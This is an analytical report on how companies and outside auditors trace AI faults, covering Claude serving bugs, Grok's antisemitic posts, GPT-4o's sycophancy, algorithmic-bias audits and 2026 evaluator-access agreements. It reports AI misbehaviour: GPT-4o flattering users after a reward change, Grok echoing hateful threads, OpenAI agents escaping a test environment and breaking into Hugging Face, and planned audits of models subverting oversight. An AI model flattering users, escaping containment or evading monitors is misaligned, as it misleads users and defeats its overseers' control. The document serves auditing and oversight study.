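Anthropic's engineers could inspect the weights, the code and the servers, yet they needed weeks to trace the faults. They had run benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks, and had released changes to small groups first. These tests missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited the engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. Each fault caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to any one cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change to the servers.

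Anthropic disclosed the problems in stages. It first announced, in a notice that Willison (2025) reproduced at the time, that a faulty rollout of its serving software had degraded Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours. By 9 September, according to Willison, it had added two more problems, one affecting Sonnet 4 for almost a month and the other affecting Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's log of the investigation, shows that the company added Opus 3 to the list of affected models on 12 September. It published the full account on 17 September, 43 days after the routing fault began.

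The notice of 9 September listed Sonnet 4 among the models with the later fault, but eight days later Anthropic wrote that it could not reproduce the compiler fault on Sonnet 4 and had undone the change there as a precaution.

Anthropic also said that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Nothing in its account contradicts this, but users had no way to check. To them, a deliberate switch to cheaper processing at busy times could look much like a routing fault that got worse after a change in load balancing.

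### Complaints about Claude Code in 2026

Similar complaints returned in March 2026, but this time the causes were in the product built around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives three:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long periods of thinking made the program appear frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
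- On 26 March, it introduced a way to save computing in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The program was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once, but it went on deleting it at every turn. Claude kept working while forgetting why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between uses of a tool and normally 100 words in a final answer. It removed the line on 20 April.

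Anthropic says the API was unaffected. Each change affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like a general but inconsistent decline. As Willison (2026) noted, the complaints had a real basis, but the models themselves were not the cause.

The memory fault had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. At first, two unrelated experiments made the fault hard for Anthropic's staff to reproduce. One ran only inside the company and affected how the servers queued messages. The other changed how the program displayed Claude's reasoning, which suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use exactly the version that customers get.

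Several weeks of testing before the release had shown no harm from the length limits in the system prompt. The engineers later found the fault by ablation, removing individual lines from the prompt and measuring the effect of each removal on a broader set of tests. On one test, the length limits had lowered the performance of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by about 3%. The engineers could attribute the drop to a single line because they could keep the model and the rest of the prompt the same.

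The lower effort setting was a different sort of problem because Anthropic had chosen it deliberately and told users about it in the program. From its tests, Anthropic had correctly predicted slightly worse results and much shorter waits for most tasks, but it had wrongly expected customers to prefer the shorter waits.

LeadDev quoted a commentator who called the published account constructive but questioned its timing. On 23 April, seven weeks after the first change, Anthropic reset customers' usage limits to make amends.

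Source code can be more useful than weights for finding faults like this. Anthropic had two of its models review the code change behind the memory fault. Opus 4.7 found the fault when it could also see the related code, while Opus 4.6 did not.

Outsiders can do this too if the code is public, as it is for OpenAI's Codex. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo and the Codex team (2025) investigated complaints that Codex had been getting worse. They found some smaller faults and gradual shifts in behaviour, but no single large cause. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch, an outside developer, says the investigation missed a slowdown introduced by a release on 1 October. Fitch reported it in January 2026 with the responsible code and a way to reproduce it.

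### Grok's antisemitic posts

On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Some of its Nazi references appeared without any prompting, as reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). People soon offered several explanations:

- Elon Musk, who owns xAI, wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", a remark quoted in PBS's *Why does the AI-powered chatbot Grok post false, offensive things on X* (2025).
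- Solomon Messing of New York University thought that a change in training was more likely than a system prompt, but said it was hard to be sure. He was speaking for Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*.
- Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, suspected that xAI had quietly launched a new model, Grok 4, and would probably have to retrain it, according to Value The Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*.
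- A commentary on CBS News pointed to Grok's published system prompt as a likely factor.

The system prompt was public because of an incident in May, when Grok repeatedly brought up "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorised edit and began to publish its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. In July, outsiders could therefore see a recently added line telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided it could substantiate them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk blames user prompts for Grok's wave of anti-Semitic posts* reports that xAI removed this line on the night of 8 July.

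xAI's own explanation, published on the night of 11 July, was different again. An update to code "upstream" of the bot had accidentally added a set of old instructions to its prompt. These were active for 16 hours, until xAI switched the bot off. The company ran ablations and blamed three of the instructions, which Willison (2025) quotes. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, they made the bot continue in the spirit of hateful posts in the same thread.

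This account is plausible, and an ablation was the right experiment. But xAI published only its conclusion, not how often Grok gave hateful answers with and without each line, so readers can't tell whether all three lines were needed or one would have been enough.

The public record did not settle the matter either. *Groks instructies*, a Dutch-language site, reproduces xAI's statement, including the added instructions, and the line that outsiders had noticed on GitHub isn't among them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that xAI even kept a version of that line in its revised prompt, with a demand for empirical evidence. Nobody outside xAI could inspect the upstream code or compare the weights from before and after 7 July.

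Grok's recovery was not enough to identify the cause, because xAI had changed too much at once. Within a few days, it announced that it was blocking hate speech before Grok could post it, edited the published prompt, deleted the old instructions and released Grok 4. Any of these might have reduced the number of hateful posts.

About a week after the posts, Grok 4 answered "MechaHitler" when people asked for its surname. According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), the model had no surname, so it searched the web and found jokes about the incident. A tester who saw only the answer could easily have mistaken this for a return of the earlier fault.

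### A test of Grok's prompts from outside

The New York Times ran a better experiment on a related question. Its reporters used Grok's API to ask 41 political questions from a research organisation's survey under system prompts that xAI had used on different dates, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. If the model behind the API stayed the same during the test, only the prompts could explain lasting differences between the answers.

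FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes results showing that, by the 11 July prompt, Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions and to the left on about a third. Most of the answers that moved left were about social issues such as abortion. A version of Grok for businesses, which runs without xAI's editorial prompts, gave much more neutral answers.

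The experiment is good evidence that the published prompts changed Grok's political answers. It doesn't test xAI's explanation for the antisemitic posts, because the old instructions weren't in the published prompts. An outsider could add those instructions to an API request, since xAI's statement lists them. But repeating the incident faithfully would also require the model running on 8 July, the software around it and the threads it was answering.

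### GPT-4o's flattery

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI responded by editing the system prompt on Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI first explained on 29 April that it had been trying to improve the model's default personality, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). Three days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update had combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data, and that each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

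One of the changes added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI combines several such signals to score answers during reinforcement learning. It believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the user ratings probably increased the flattery because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

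An invented example shows how two changes can be harmless separately and harmful together. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while each of two new signals scores the flattering answer 0.4 higher. If one new signal gets 20% of the weight and the main signal 80%, the honest answer wins by

$$0.8 \times 0.2 - 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.08$$

If both new signals get 20%, the main signal keeps only 60%, and the difference becomes

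$$0.6 \times 0.2 - 0.4 \times 0.4 = -0.04$$

The flattering answer now wins, although neither signal alone would have caused this. Case A in the earlier table shows the same pattern.

OpenAI's tests did not detect the sycophancy. The standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users in a trial seemed to like the new version. No test required for release measured sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but they were mainly concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly report flattery. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results than to these impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

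OpenAI was fairly cautious about the cause. It called its explanation an "early assessment" and said that each change "may have played a part". It also noted that memory made flattery worse in some cases, but said it had no evidence of a broad effect. This caution was appropriate, because the rollback had removed all the changes together. The rollback is good evidence that something in the update caused the flattery, but it doesn't show how much the new reward signal contributed.

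Outsiders can't conclude that a system prompt caused a chatbot's bad behavior just because the behavior improved after the prompt changed. OpenAI says its emergency edit to GPT-4o's system prompt quickly reduced much of the harm, but it blamed the model's training for the problem. xAI also edited Grok's system prompt, but it blamed the prompt itself. In both cases, the public saw a chatbot behave badly and then improve after the company changed its prompt.

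### What outsiders can separate with queries

Outsiders can't swap a system's components, but they can sometimes find two endpoints that share most of their components. If only one of them fails, the cause is probably something they don't share.

| Comparison | What it can separate | What it can't separate |
|---|---|---|
| The app and the API | Faults in the product from faults in the model or its servers | The prompt, filters and tools within the app |
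| Two providers of one model | One provider's faults from faults in the weights | Hardware, routing and settings at that provider |
| Old and new answers from one endpoint | The time before a change from the time after it | All the components that changed in between |

Comparing the app with the API would have worked well for Claude Code in April 2026. A developer who sent the same coding tasks directly to the API and got answers of the usual quality could have concluded that the cause was probably in the product. Users could also have distinguished some of the causes within the product by setting the effort back to high, or by comparing a new session with one that had been idle for more than an hour, though few would have thought of the second test.

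During Grok's 16 hours of bad behaviour, testers could have made the same kind of comparison by sending the bot's threads to xAI's API. Normal answers would have supported xAI's statement that no other service was affected. If the bot and the API were using the same model, they would also have been evidence against a fault in the weights.

In August 2025, Sonnet 4 sometimes inserted stray characters into its output on Anthropic's own API, but not on Bedrock or Vertex AI. A tester who compared the providers could reasonably have ruled out the weights as the cause, but could not have known whether a chip, a compiler or a setting was responsible. The statistical tests of endpoints described earlier could detect subtler differences.

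Finding a rare fault takes many requests. A tester would have needed about 370 requests for a 95% chance of hitting the routing fault when it affected 0.8% of requests, and 18 in the worst hour. At the peak rate on Bedrock, 0.18%, the tester would have needed about 1,700, and on Vertex AI at least 750,000. These figures assume independent requests. Conversations tended to stay on the same server, so the tester would have had to start a new one for each request. The tester would also have had to recognise a misrouted answer, which may have been only slightly worse than usual.

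Dated records are useful only if someone starts keeping them before the failure. A tester who sends the same few hundred prompts every day, with the same settings, can rule out harder questions from users as the cause and narrow down when the change happened. To match that date to a cause, the tester needs to know what the company changed. Complaints about Claude jumped on the day of the load-balancing change, and even Anthropic's engineers missed the connection at first.

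None of these comparisons could have separated the suspected training-related causes of GPT-4o's flattery. Users could have switched off ChatGPT's memory to see whether saved information made the flattery worse. But the new reward signal and the newer training data both affected the model's weights, so users saw only their combined effect. To measure them separately, OpenAI would have had to train one version without the reward signal and another without the newer data. Its May 2025 account doesn't report such an experiment.

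## Tracing bias without opening the model: a health-care algorithm and job adverts

Outsiders have sometimes traced a fault much further than GPT-4o's users could, without seeing a model's internals. In 2019, researchers found why a health-care algorithm underestimated how much help Black patients needed. Between 2019 and 2021, others showed that Facebook's software, not just its advertisers, caused men and women to see different job adverts. The health researchers had detailed records of the algorithm and its patients, while the advert researchers had only the access any paying advertiser gets, but could design their own experiments.

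### A risk score for extra care

Many US health systems offer extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex illnesses. These programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to choose who gets a place. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one of the most widely used tools.

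The algorithm calculated a risk score for each patient from the previous year's insurance claims. The hospital in the study automatically put patients above the 97th percentile forward for the programme. For other patients above the 55th, it asked the patient's own doctor to decide whether the programme would help.

The researchers had records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The records contained the algorithm's inputs and scores, and the patients' later outcomes, including diagnoses, laboratory results and costs. The researchers also knew the training target, the quantity the developers had trained the algorithm to predict.

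If a score measures need equally well for both groups, Black and white patients with the same score should be equally ill on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[H \mid R, \text{Black}] = \mathbb{E}[H \mid R, \text{white}]$$

Here $R$ is the risk score and $H$ is a measure of health, such as the number of chronic illnesses. The algorithm failed this test. At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients, with averages of 4.8 and 3.8.

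An auditor who compared only selection rates, as in New York's hiring law, could easily have missed the problem and might have concluded that the algorithm favoured Black patients. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those the algorithm selected automatically, so it selected them about 1.6 times as often as white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues instead compared illness at equal scores, because the hospital used the scores to decide who needed help.

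### Cost in place of illness

The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost, not how ill the patient would be. It did this accurately for both groups, according to slides about the study in SCAN Health Plan's *Dissecting algorithmic bias*. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The averages for the whole sample show the pattern:

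| Average per patient per year | White patients | Black patients | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score (percentile) | 50 | 52 | 2 points higher |
| Cost of care | $7,540 | $8,442 | 12% more |
| Chronic illnesses | 1.20 | 1.90 | 58% more |
| Outpatient visits | 4.94 | 4.31 | 13% fewer |
| Emergency visits | 0.19 | 0.35 | 84% more |

Black patients were much sicker on average, but their care cost only slightly more and their scores were only slightly higher. Even when the two groups' care cost the same, Black patients needed more emergency treatment for complications of diabetes and high blood pressure, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

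To estimate how much the bias mattered, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. As NIHCM's *Research Insights* outlines, they replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of Black patients in the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The exact figure depends on the measure of health, since a count of illnesses treats mild and severe ones equally. But Black patients also showed more signs of uncontrolled illness than white patients with the same score, so there is little doubt about the direction of the bias.

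The scores and health records showed that the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs. The cost records showed that it predicted costs well, so it had not simply failed to learn its task. Both could be true because the algorithm was trained to predict costs rather than health needs.

The researchers had far more than query access, although they couldn't see the algorithm's internal calculations. A tester who could only submit made-up patients might have learned which claims raised the score. But made-up patients have no later illnesses to compare with their scores, and the tester couldn't tell from a score alone whether it stood for cost or need. Obermeyer and colleagues write that outside audits can document a disparity, but researchers can only guess at its cause without the training data, the objective and the prediction method.

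### Separating the platform from the advertiser

An employer who advertises on Facebook writes the advert, chooses an audience and sets a budget. Facebook then decides who in that audience sees the advert by running an auction each time a user has a free advert slot. The auction takes into account each advertiser's bid, how likely people are to act on the advert, and how interesting Facebook expects this user to find it.

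A job advert may reach mostly men for several reasons. The employer may have targeted men, or other advertisers may have outbid the employer for women. More men may have been online, or men may have clicked on the advert more often. Facebook's software may also have predicted that men would be more interested. In March 2019, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sued Facebook over discrimination in housing adverts, and Facebook said the department had "no evidence" that the company's delivery system played a role.

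In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) collected such evidence by spending more than $8,500 on running their own adverts. They ran adverts for different jobs at the same time, with the same audience and budget, so targeting, competition and the time of day affected all the adverts equally. Only the adverts' content and the pages they linked to differed.

Keeping the budget the same was important. When the researchers ran one advert with daily budgets from $1 to $50, its audience went from over 55% men at the low end to under 45% at the high end. A likely reason is that women are more expensive to reach, so an advertiser with a small budget loses more of the auctions for them.

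Facebook reported the gender and location of an advert's viewers but not their race. The researchers therefore used North Carolina's voter records, which include race, to build an audience of white voters from one set of areas and Black voters from another, so that a viewer's location indicated their race. They could not classify the views from outside these areas, which made up about 10% of the total.

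In the most extreme cases, adverts for jobs in the lumber industry reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, adverts for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female, and adverts for taxi drivers reached one that was 75% Black. Neither the employer's targeting nor competition from other advertisers can explain these differences, though other adverts for the same jobs might reach different audiences.

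### An image that only software could read

Ali and colleagues then changed one part of an advert at a time. They started with two adverts that had no text and a blank image, one linked to a bodybuilding site and the other to a cosmetics site. Men made up 48% of the audience for the bodybuilding advert and 40% for the cosmetics advert. Adding text and a headline changed little. Adding a picture made the bodybuilding audience more than 75% male and the cosmetics audience more than 90% female.

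Facebook's software might have learned from who clicked on each picture, or it might have analysed the pictures directly. The gap appeared as soon as the adverts began to run, before many people could have clicked. When the researchers swapped the two pictures after six and a half hours, the audiences reversed within an hour, but men's and women's click rates did not change significantly.

For a more direct test, they made pictures 98% transparent. Users saw a white square, but the image data were still in the file. The adverts were targeted at all US adults. When the invisible pictures showed stereotypically male subjects, about 58% of the people reached were men, compared with about 44% for stereotypically female subjects. The visible versions reached similar audiences. Users couldn't have reacted differently to white squares that looked the same, so the software was almost certainly classifying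 the images automatically.

This experiment is a partial exception to Casper and colleagues' point that black-box auditors can't study a system's components separately. It separated users' reactions from the predictions of Facebook's software because the software could detect something users couldn't see. Such opportunities are rare, and the result still didn't show how the classifier worked. The researchers couldn't tell whether it used the hidden image data or faint traces left in the white square.

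### Two jobs with the same requirements

Facebook could still have defended unequal delivery of job adverts. Title VII, a US law against employment discrimination, lets employers prefer people with qualifications that a job really requires. If more men than women in the audience had worked in forestry, Facebook could have argued that its software was showing the lumber advert to the people best qualified for the job.

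*Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) tested this defence by advertising pairs of jobs that had similar requirements but were at companies with different proportions of men and women. For instance, it paired a delivery job at Domino's, where 98% of drivers were men, with one at Instacart, where more than half were women. Anyone qualified for one job should be qualified for the other, so if Instacart's advert reaches relatively more women, differences in qualifications can't explain it.

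The pairing also solves a measurement problem. Let $o$ be the share of women among the qualified people who are online, and let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the shares of women among those who see each advert. If delivery depended only on qualifications, both $s_1$ and $s_2$ should equal $o$. The researchers couldn't measure $o$, but it was the same for both adverts, so they could simply check whether $s_1 = s_2$. They used a standard test:

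$$Z = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt{\hat s\,(1-\hat s)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of views, and $\hat s$ is the share of women across both adverts combined. A difference is significant if $Z$ is above 1.96 or below −1.96. In one trial on LinkedIn, women accounted for 233 of 474 views of the Domino's advert (49%) and 232 of 426 views of the Instacart advert (54%). This gives a $Z$ of about 1.6, so chance could explain the difference.

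The researchers ran every pair on Facebook and LinkedIn in February 2021, with three audiences. They first chose the "conversion" objective, where the platform tries to find people likely to act on the advert. On Facebook they also tried "reach", where the platform tries to show the advert to as many people as possible. The table gives the number of trials with a significant difference between men and women.

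| Job | Employers compared | Facebook, conversion | Facebook, reach | LinkedIn, conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's and Instacart | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Software engineer | Nvidia and Netflix | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive and Reeds Jewelers | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

The evidence against Facebook is strong, and the skew matched the existing workforces. Some of the workforce figures are rough, and the one for Domino's comes from a report on British stores, but the researchers used them only to choose the pairs. The match in qualifications is least convincing for the sales jobs, since knowing about cars may well help someone sell them.

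LinkedIn's single significant result was close to the threshold, and nine tests at the 5% level have a 37% chance of producing at least one false alarm even if there is no skew. But the LinkedIn samples were small. A test the size of the Domino's and Instacart trial has at least an 80% chance of detecting a real gap only if the gap is at least about nine percentage points, so the audit may have missed a smaller skew on LinkedIn. The researchers also couldn't infer the viewer's gender for 31% to 44% of LinkedIn views in the trials for which they give figures.

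The gaps were smaller with "reach" than with "conversion" but usually still there, so Facebook's software caused at least part of the skew. The employer's choice of "conversion" may have added to it, because an employer who asks for likely applicants might unintentionally be asking for mostly men.

Neither audit could trace the cause much further into Facebook's system. Imana and colleagues thought the software might have learned from data that reflected existing workforces, but they couldn't check without access to the data. The researchers also couldn't see how the software weighed a picture against the text or against a user's past behaviour. Ali and colleagues could therefore suggest only broad remedies, such as switching off the optimisation for some adverts or requiring it to meet a fairness standard. The health researchers, by contrast, knew what the algorithm they studied had been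 predicting, so they could name the specific choice its developers needed to change.

### Whether finding the cause is the auditor's job

Cathy O'Neil, a professional auditor, argues on her blog mathbabe that an audit should decide whether something is going wrong, and that the people who fix the system should work out where. One of her examples is the health-care algorithm made by Optum. If it treats Black patients badly, she thinks an audit that shows this has done its job. She doesn't care about a system's underlying reasoning, provided it consistently passes a good set of tests for discrimination.

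She also sees a conflict of interest in combining the two jobs. An auditor who gets paid for repairs has an incentive to find problems that need repairing, or to report only the ones they can fix.

Casper and colleagues warn that repairs which miss the cause may not last. They also want auditors to see records of how developers built a system, so that auditors can trace a harm to a deliberate choice and check how the company responded to its own test results. On conflicts of interest, Casper and colleagues point out that US law already requires financial auditors to be independent of the companies they audit. A similar rule for AI could let auditors diagnose a fault but forbid them to sell the repair.

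The health-care study supports O'Neil on one point, because comparing patients with equal scores showed the harm without identifying its cause. But the researchers had to choose the right comparison, since the algorithm would have passed tests of selection rates and of how accurately it predicted costs. An auditor could see that health was the right measure only by asking what the score was supposed to represent, and asking that was already a large part of the diagnosis.

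Knowing the cause of a bias also helps in correcting it. If the company had learned only that Black patients' scores were too low, it might have added a fixed number of points to each. This might have closed the average gap, but it would not have helped white patients whose low costs also hid serious illness, and it would have needed adjusting whenever spending patterns changed. Training the algorithm to predict health instead of cost could help both groups. Obermeyer and colleagues tried several alternatives, and *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that a corrected version was much fairer and more accurate, though it gives no figures.

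The researchers then offered to help other organisations remove bias from their algorithms for free, according to NIHCM. They may still have gained reputation from finding problems, but they would not be paid for fixing them. The conflict that O'Neil describes comes mainly from how auditors are paid, and an auditor can explain a fault without being hired to fix it.

An audit that found only that men saw more of a Facebook job advert would not have shown whether the employer or Facebook had caused the difference, and so who was responsible for it. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects US platforms from liability for what other people publish on them, and in one lawsuit Facebook argued that advertisers were "wholly responsible for deciding where, how, and when to publish their ads." Courts consider whether a platform "materially contributes" to the illegal conduct, but when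 Ali and colleagues wrote, none had ruled directly on how this applied to advert delivery.

To settle several lawsuits in 2019, Facebook agreed to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit adverts by age, gender or postcode. This addressed deliberate exclusion by some advertisers, but Ali and colleagues warned that it couldn't fix a skew that arose during delivery, and that broader audiences would give Facebook's software more influence over who saw an advert. In 2021, with the limits in force, Imana and colleagues still found the skew.

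O'Neil is right that an auditor can leave much of the search to engineers. Nobody needed to examine individual weights to show that the health-care company should reconsider its training target, or that Facebook shared responsibility for who saw the job adverts. But if auditors had shown only that the outcomes were unequal, the health-care company might have adjusted the scores without changing the target, and Facebook could have kept blaming its advertisers.

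## What access outside auditors now get

In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving a few outside evaluators much more than query access. Some can now read training data, test unreleased versions of a model and question the people who built it. The companies still choose the evaluators, and their agreements set out what the evaluators may see and publish.

### METR at Anthropic

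METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests what advanced AI systems can do without human help. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team has had "employee-like access" to the company since mid-October. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or is commercially sensitive. It therefore wants evaluators to see this information and give the public their evidence and reasoning.

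According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

The first and last of these exclusions limit what METR can check. Without customer data, METR presumably has to rely on Anthropic's figures for how often Claude misbehaves in use. Not having the architecture would also make it harder for METR to build its own tools for reading a model's activations.

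Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. Other evaluators get less, under a system of three tiers that Anthropic is still developing:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
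| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic may redact and the evaluator may publicly object | None named |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards.

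These terms are much better for METR than the ones it accepted from OpenAI in June, when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR queried the model, including a "railfree" version, through an API and could read the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also answered written questions, but its communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before it was published.

### A conclusion without its evidence

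A separate METR project shows how redaction can affect a report. For about 11 weeks from mid-August, METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its employees to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* gives the main estimate, that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

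METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and includes a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and would have shown other developers how to develop AI faster, which would make the risks worse.

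That is a reasonable argument for withholding a training method. But METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own team disagreed on some points. Other experts, who will never see the evidence, might have read it differently. The public can't test METR's judgement, though it is worth much more than Anthropic's word alone.

McCandlish says this project began well before the embedded evaluations and is separate from them, so it doesn't show how Anthropic will use its power to redact under the October agreement.

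An evaluator that cooperates with a company can still criticize it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with AI research, and judged that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. One problem, which METR could not have found by querying Claude, was a survey about the use of Anthropic's models. METR thought the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and the wording of its questions.

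### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI came under pressure to allow outside scrutiny after its agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only outside investigation was carried out by three researchers over six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

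On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators. According to the announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they will get some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems, discussions with staff, and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training. The new agreements also cover how models are trained, whereas a year earlier OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had described outside assessments mainly as tests of claims already made about a model's abilities and safeguards.

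| Evaluator | What it will study | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, records of flagged behaviour, researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that its monitors may have missed | Checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, monitoring records |
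| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, researchers |
| Goodfire | What a model's internals show during training | Work inside OpenAI with Goodfire's own analysis software |

Apollo's agreement is the most precise. According to thezvi, whose blog quotes both parties, a team of six will spend four months on four claims: training did not reward models for subverting oversight, strong tests do not make them subvert it, they have not tried to subvert it during internal use, and monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. A paying customer could look for evidence against the second claim. Assessing the first requires seeing what the training rewarded, and assessing the third requires records of internal use.

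Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, even evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. Apollo might therefore have to leave out a safety decision that staff discussed but never wrote down, and say only that something is missing.

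The other agreements are narrower. Transluce has six weeks for its assessment, with a possible second one in early 2027. It can't tell the public what it finds about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will publish some of its findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, so thezvi thinks it is closer to a contractor than an auditor.

### The promise of employee-level access

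On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators with employee-level access. The November agreements do not meet that commitment. thezvi points out that they are short pilots, that the evaluators cannot read the company's Slack messages, and that OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. None of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its safety rules.

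OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, whereas the agreement covers one training run. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, will happen only if the two sides agree on its scope. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin called the METR agreement extremely narrow, though he thought the four collaborations reasonable as a first step.

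Three safety researchers who had recently lost their jobs at OpenAI also saw the agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his last week he had watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access. When he asked colleagues why these talks were happening at all, given the pledge, nobody had a good answer.

OpenAI presents the agreements as a first phase. It says its procedures balance deep access against security and confidentiality, that the evaluators helped shape them, and that the field has no standard terms yet. It also says some investigations need long periods of on-site work, while others can rely on released models or public documents. This is a good reason to give different evaluators different access, but it doesn't explain why none of them got the access Altman had promised.

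The agreed scope of an evaluation matters most when nobody yet knows where a fault lies. An evaluator with permission to study one training run would have had no reason, and probably no right, to examine the servers that made Claude's answers worse in 2025. METR's team at Anthropic could investigate a fault like that if Anthropic's own risk assessors can.

### Which limits the new access addresses

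Inside access helps with configuration mismatch if the evaluator can see which versions, prompts and filters the company uses. METR's team at Anthropic may be able to do this, but customers would still have to trust that the system stays the same after the audit. Attestation could prove which model is answering. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that every audit finding should state the conditions under which it is valid and lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. Under their plan, automated checks would monitor the system for changes, and a new release or a serious incident would trigger a new review.

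Evaluators can cover more of a model's behavior when they can study what it has already done. The transcripts from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run may contain failures that no outsider would think to provoke, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's tests. Neither the transcripts nor Transluce's search will cover everything customers might type.

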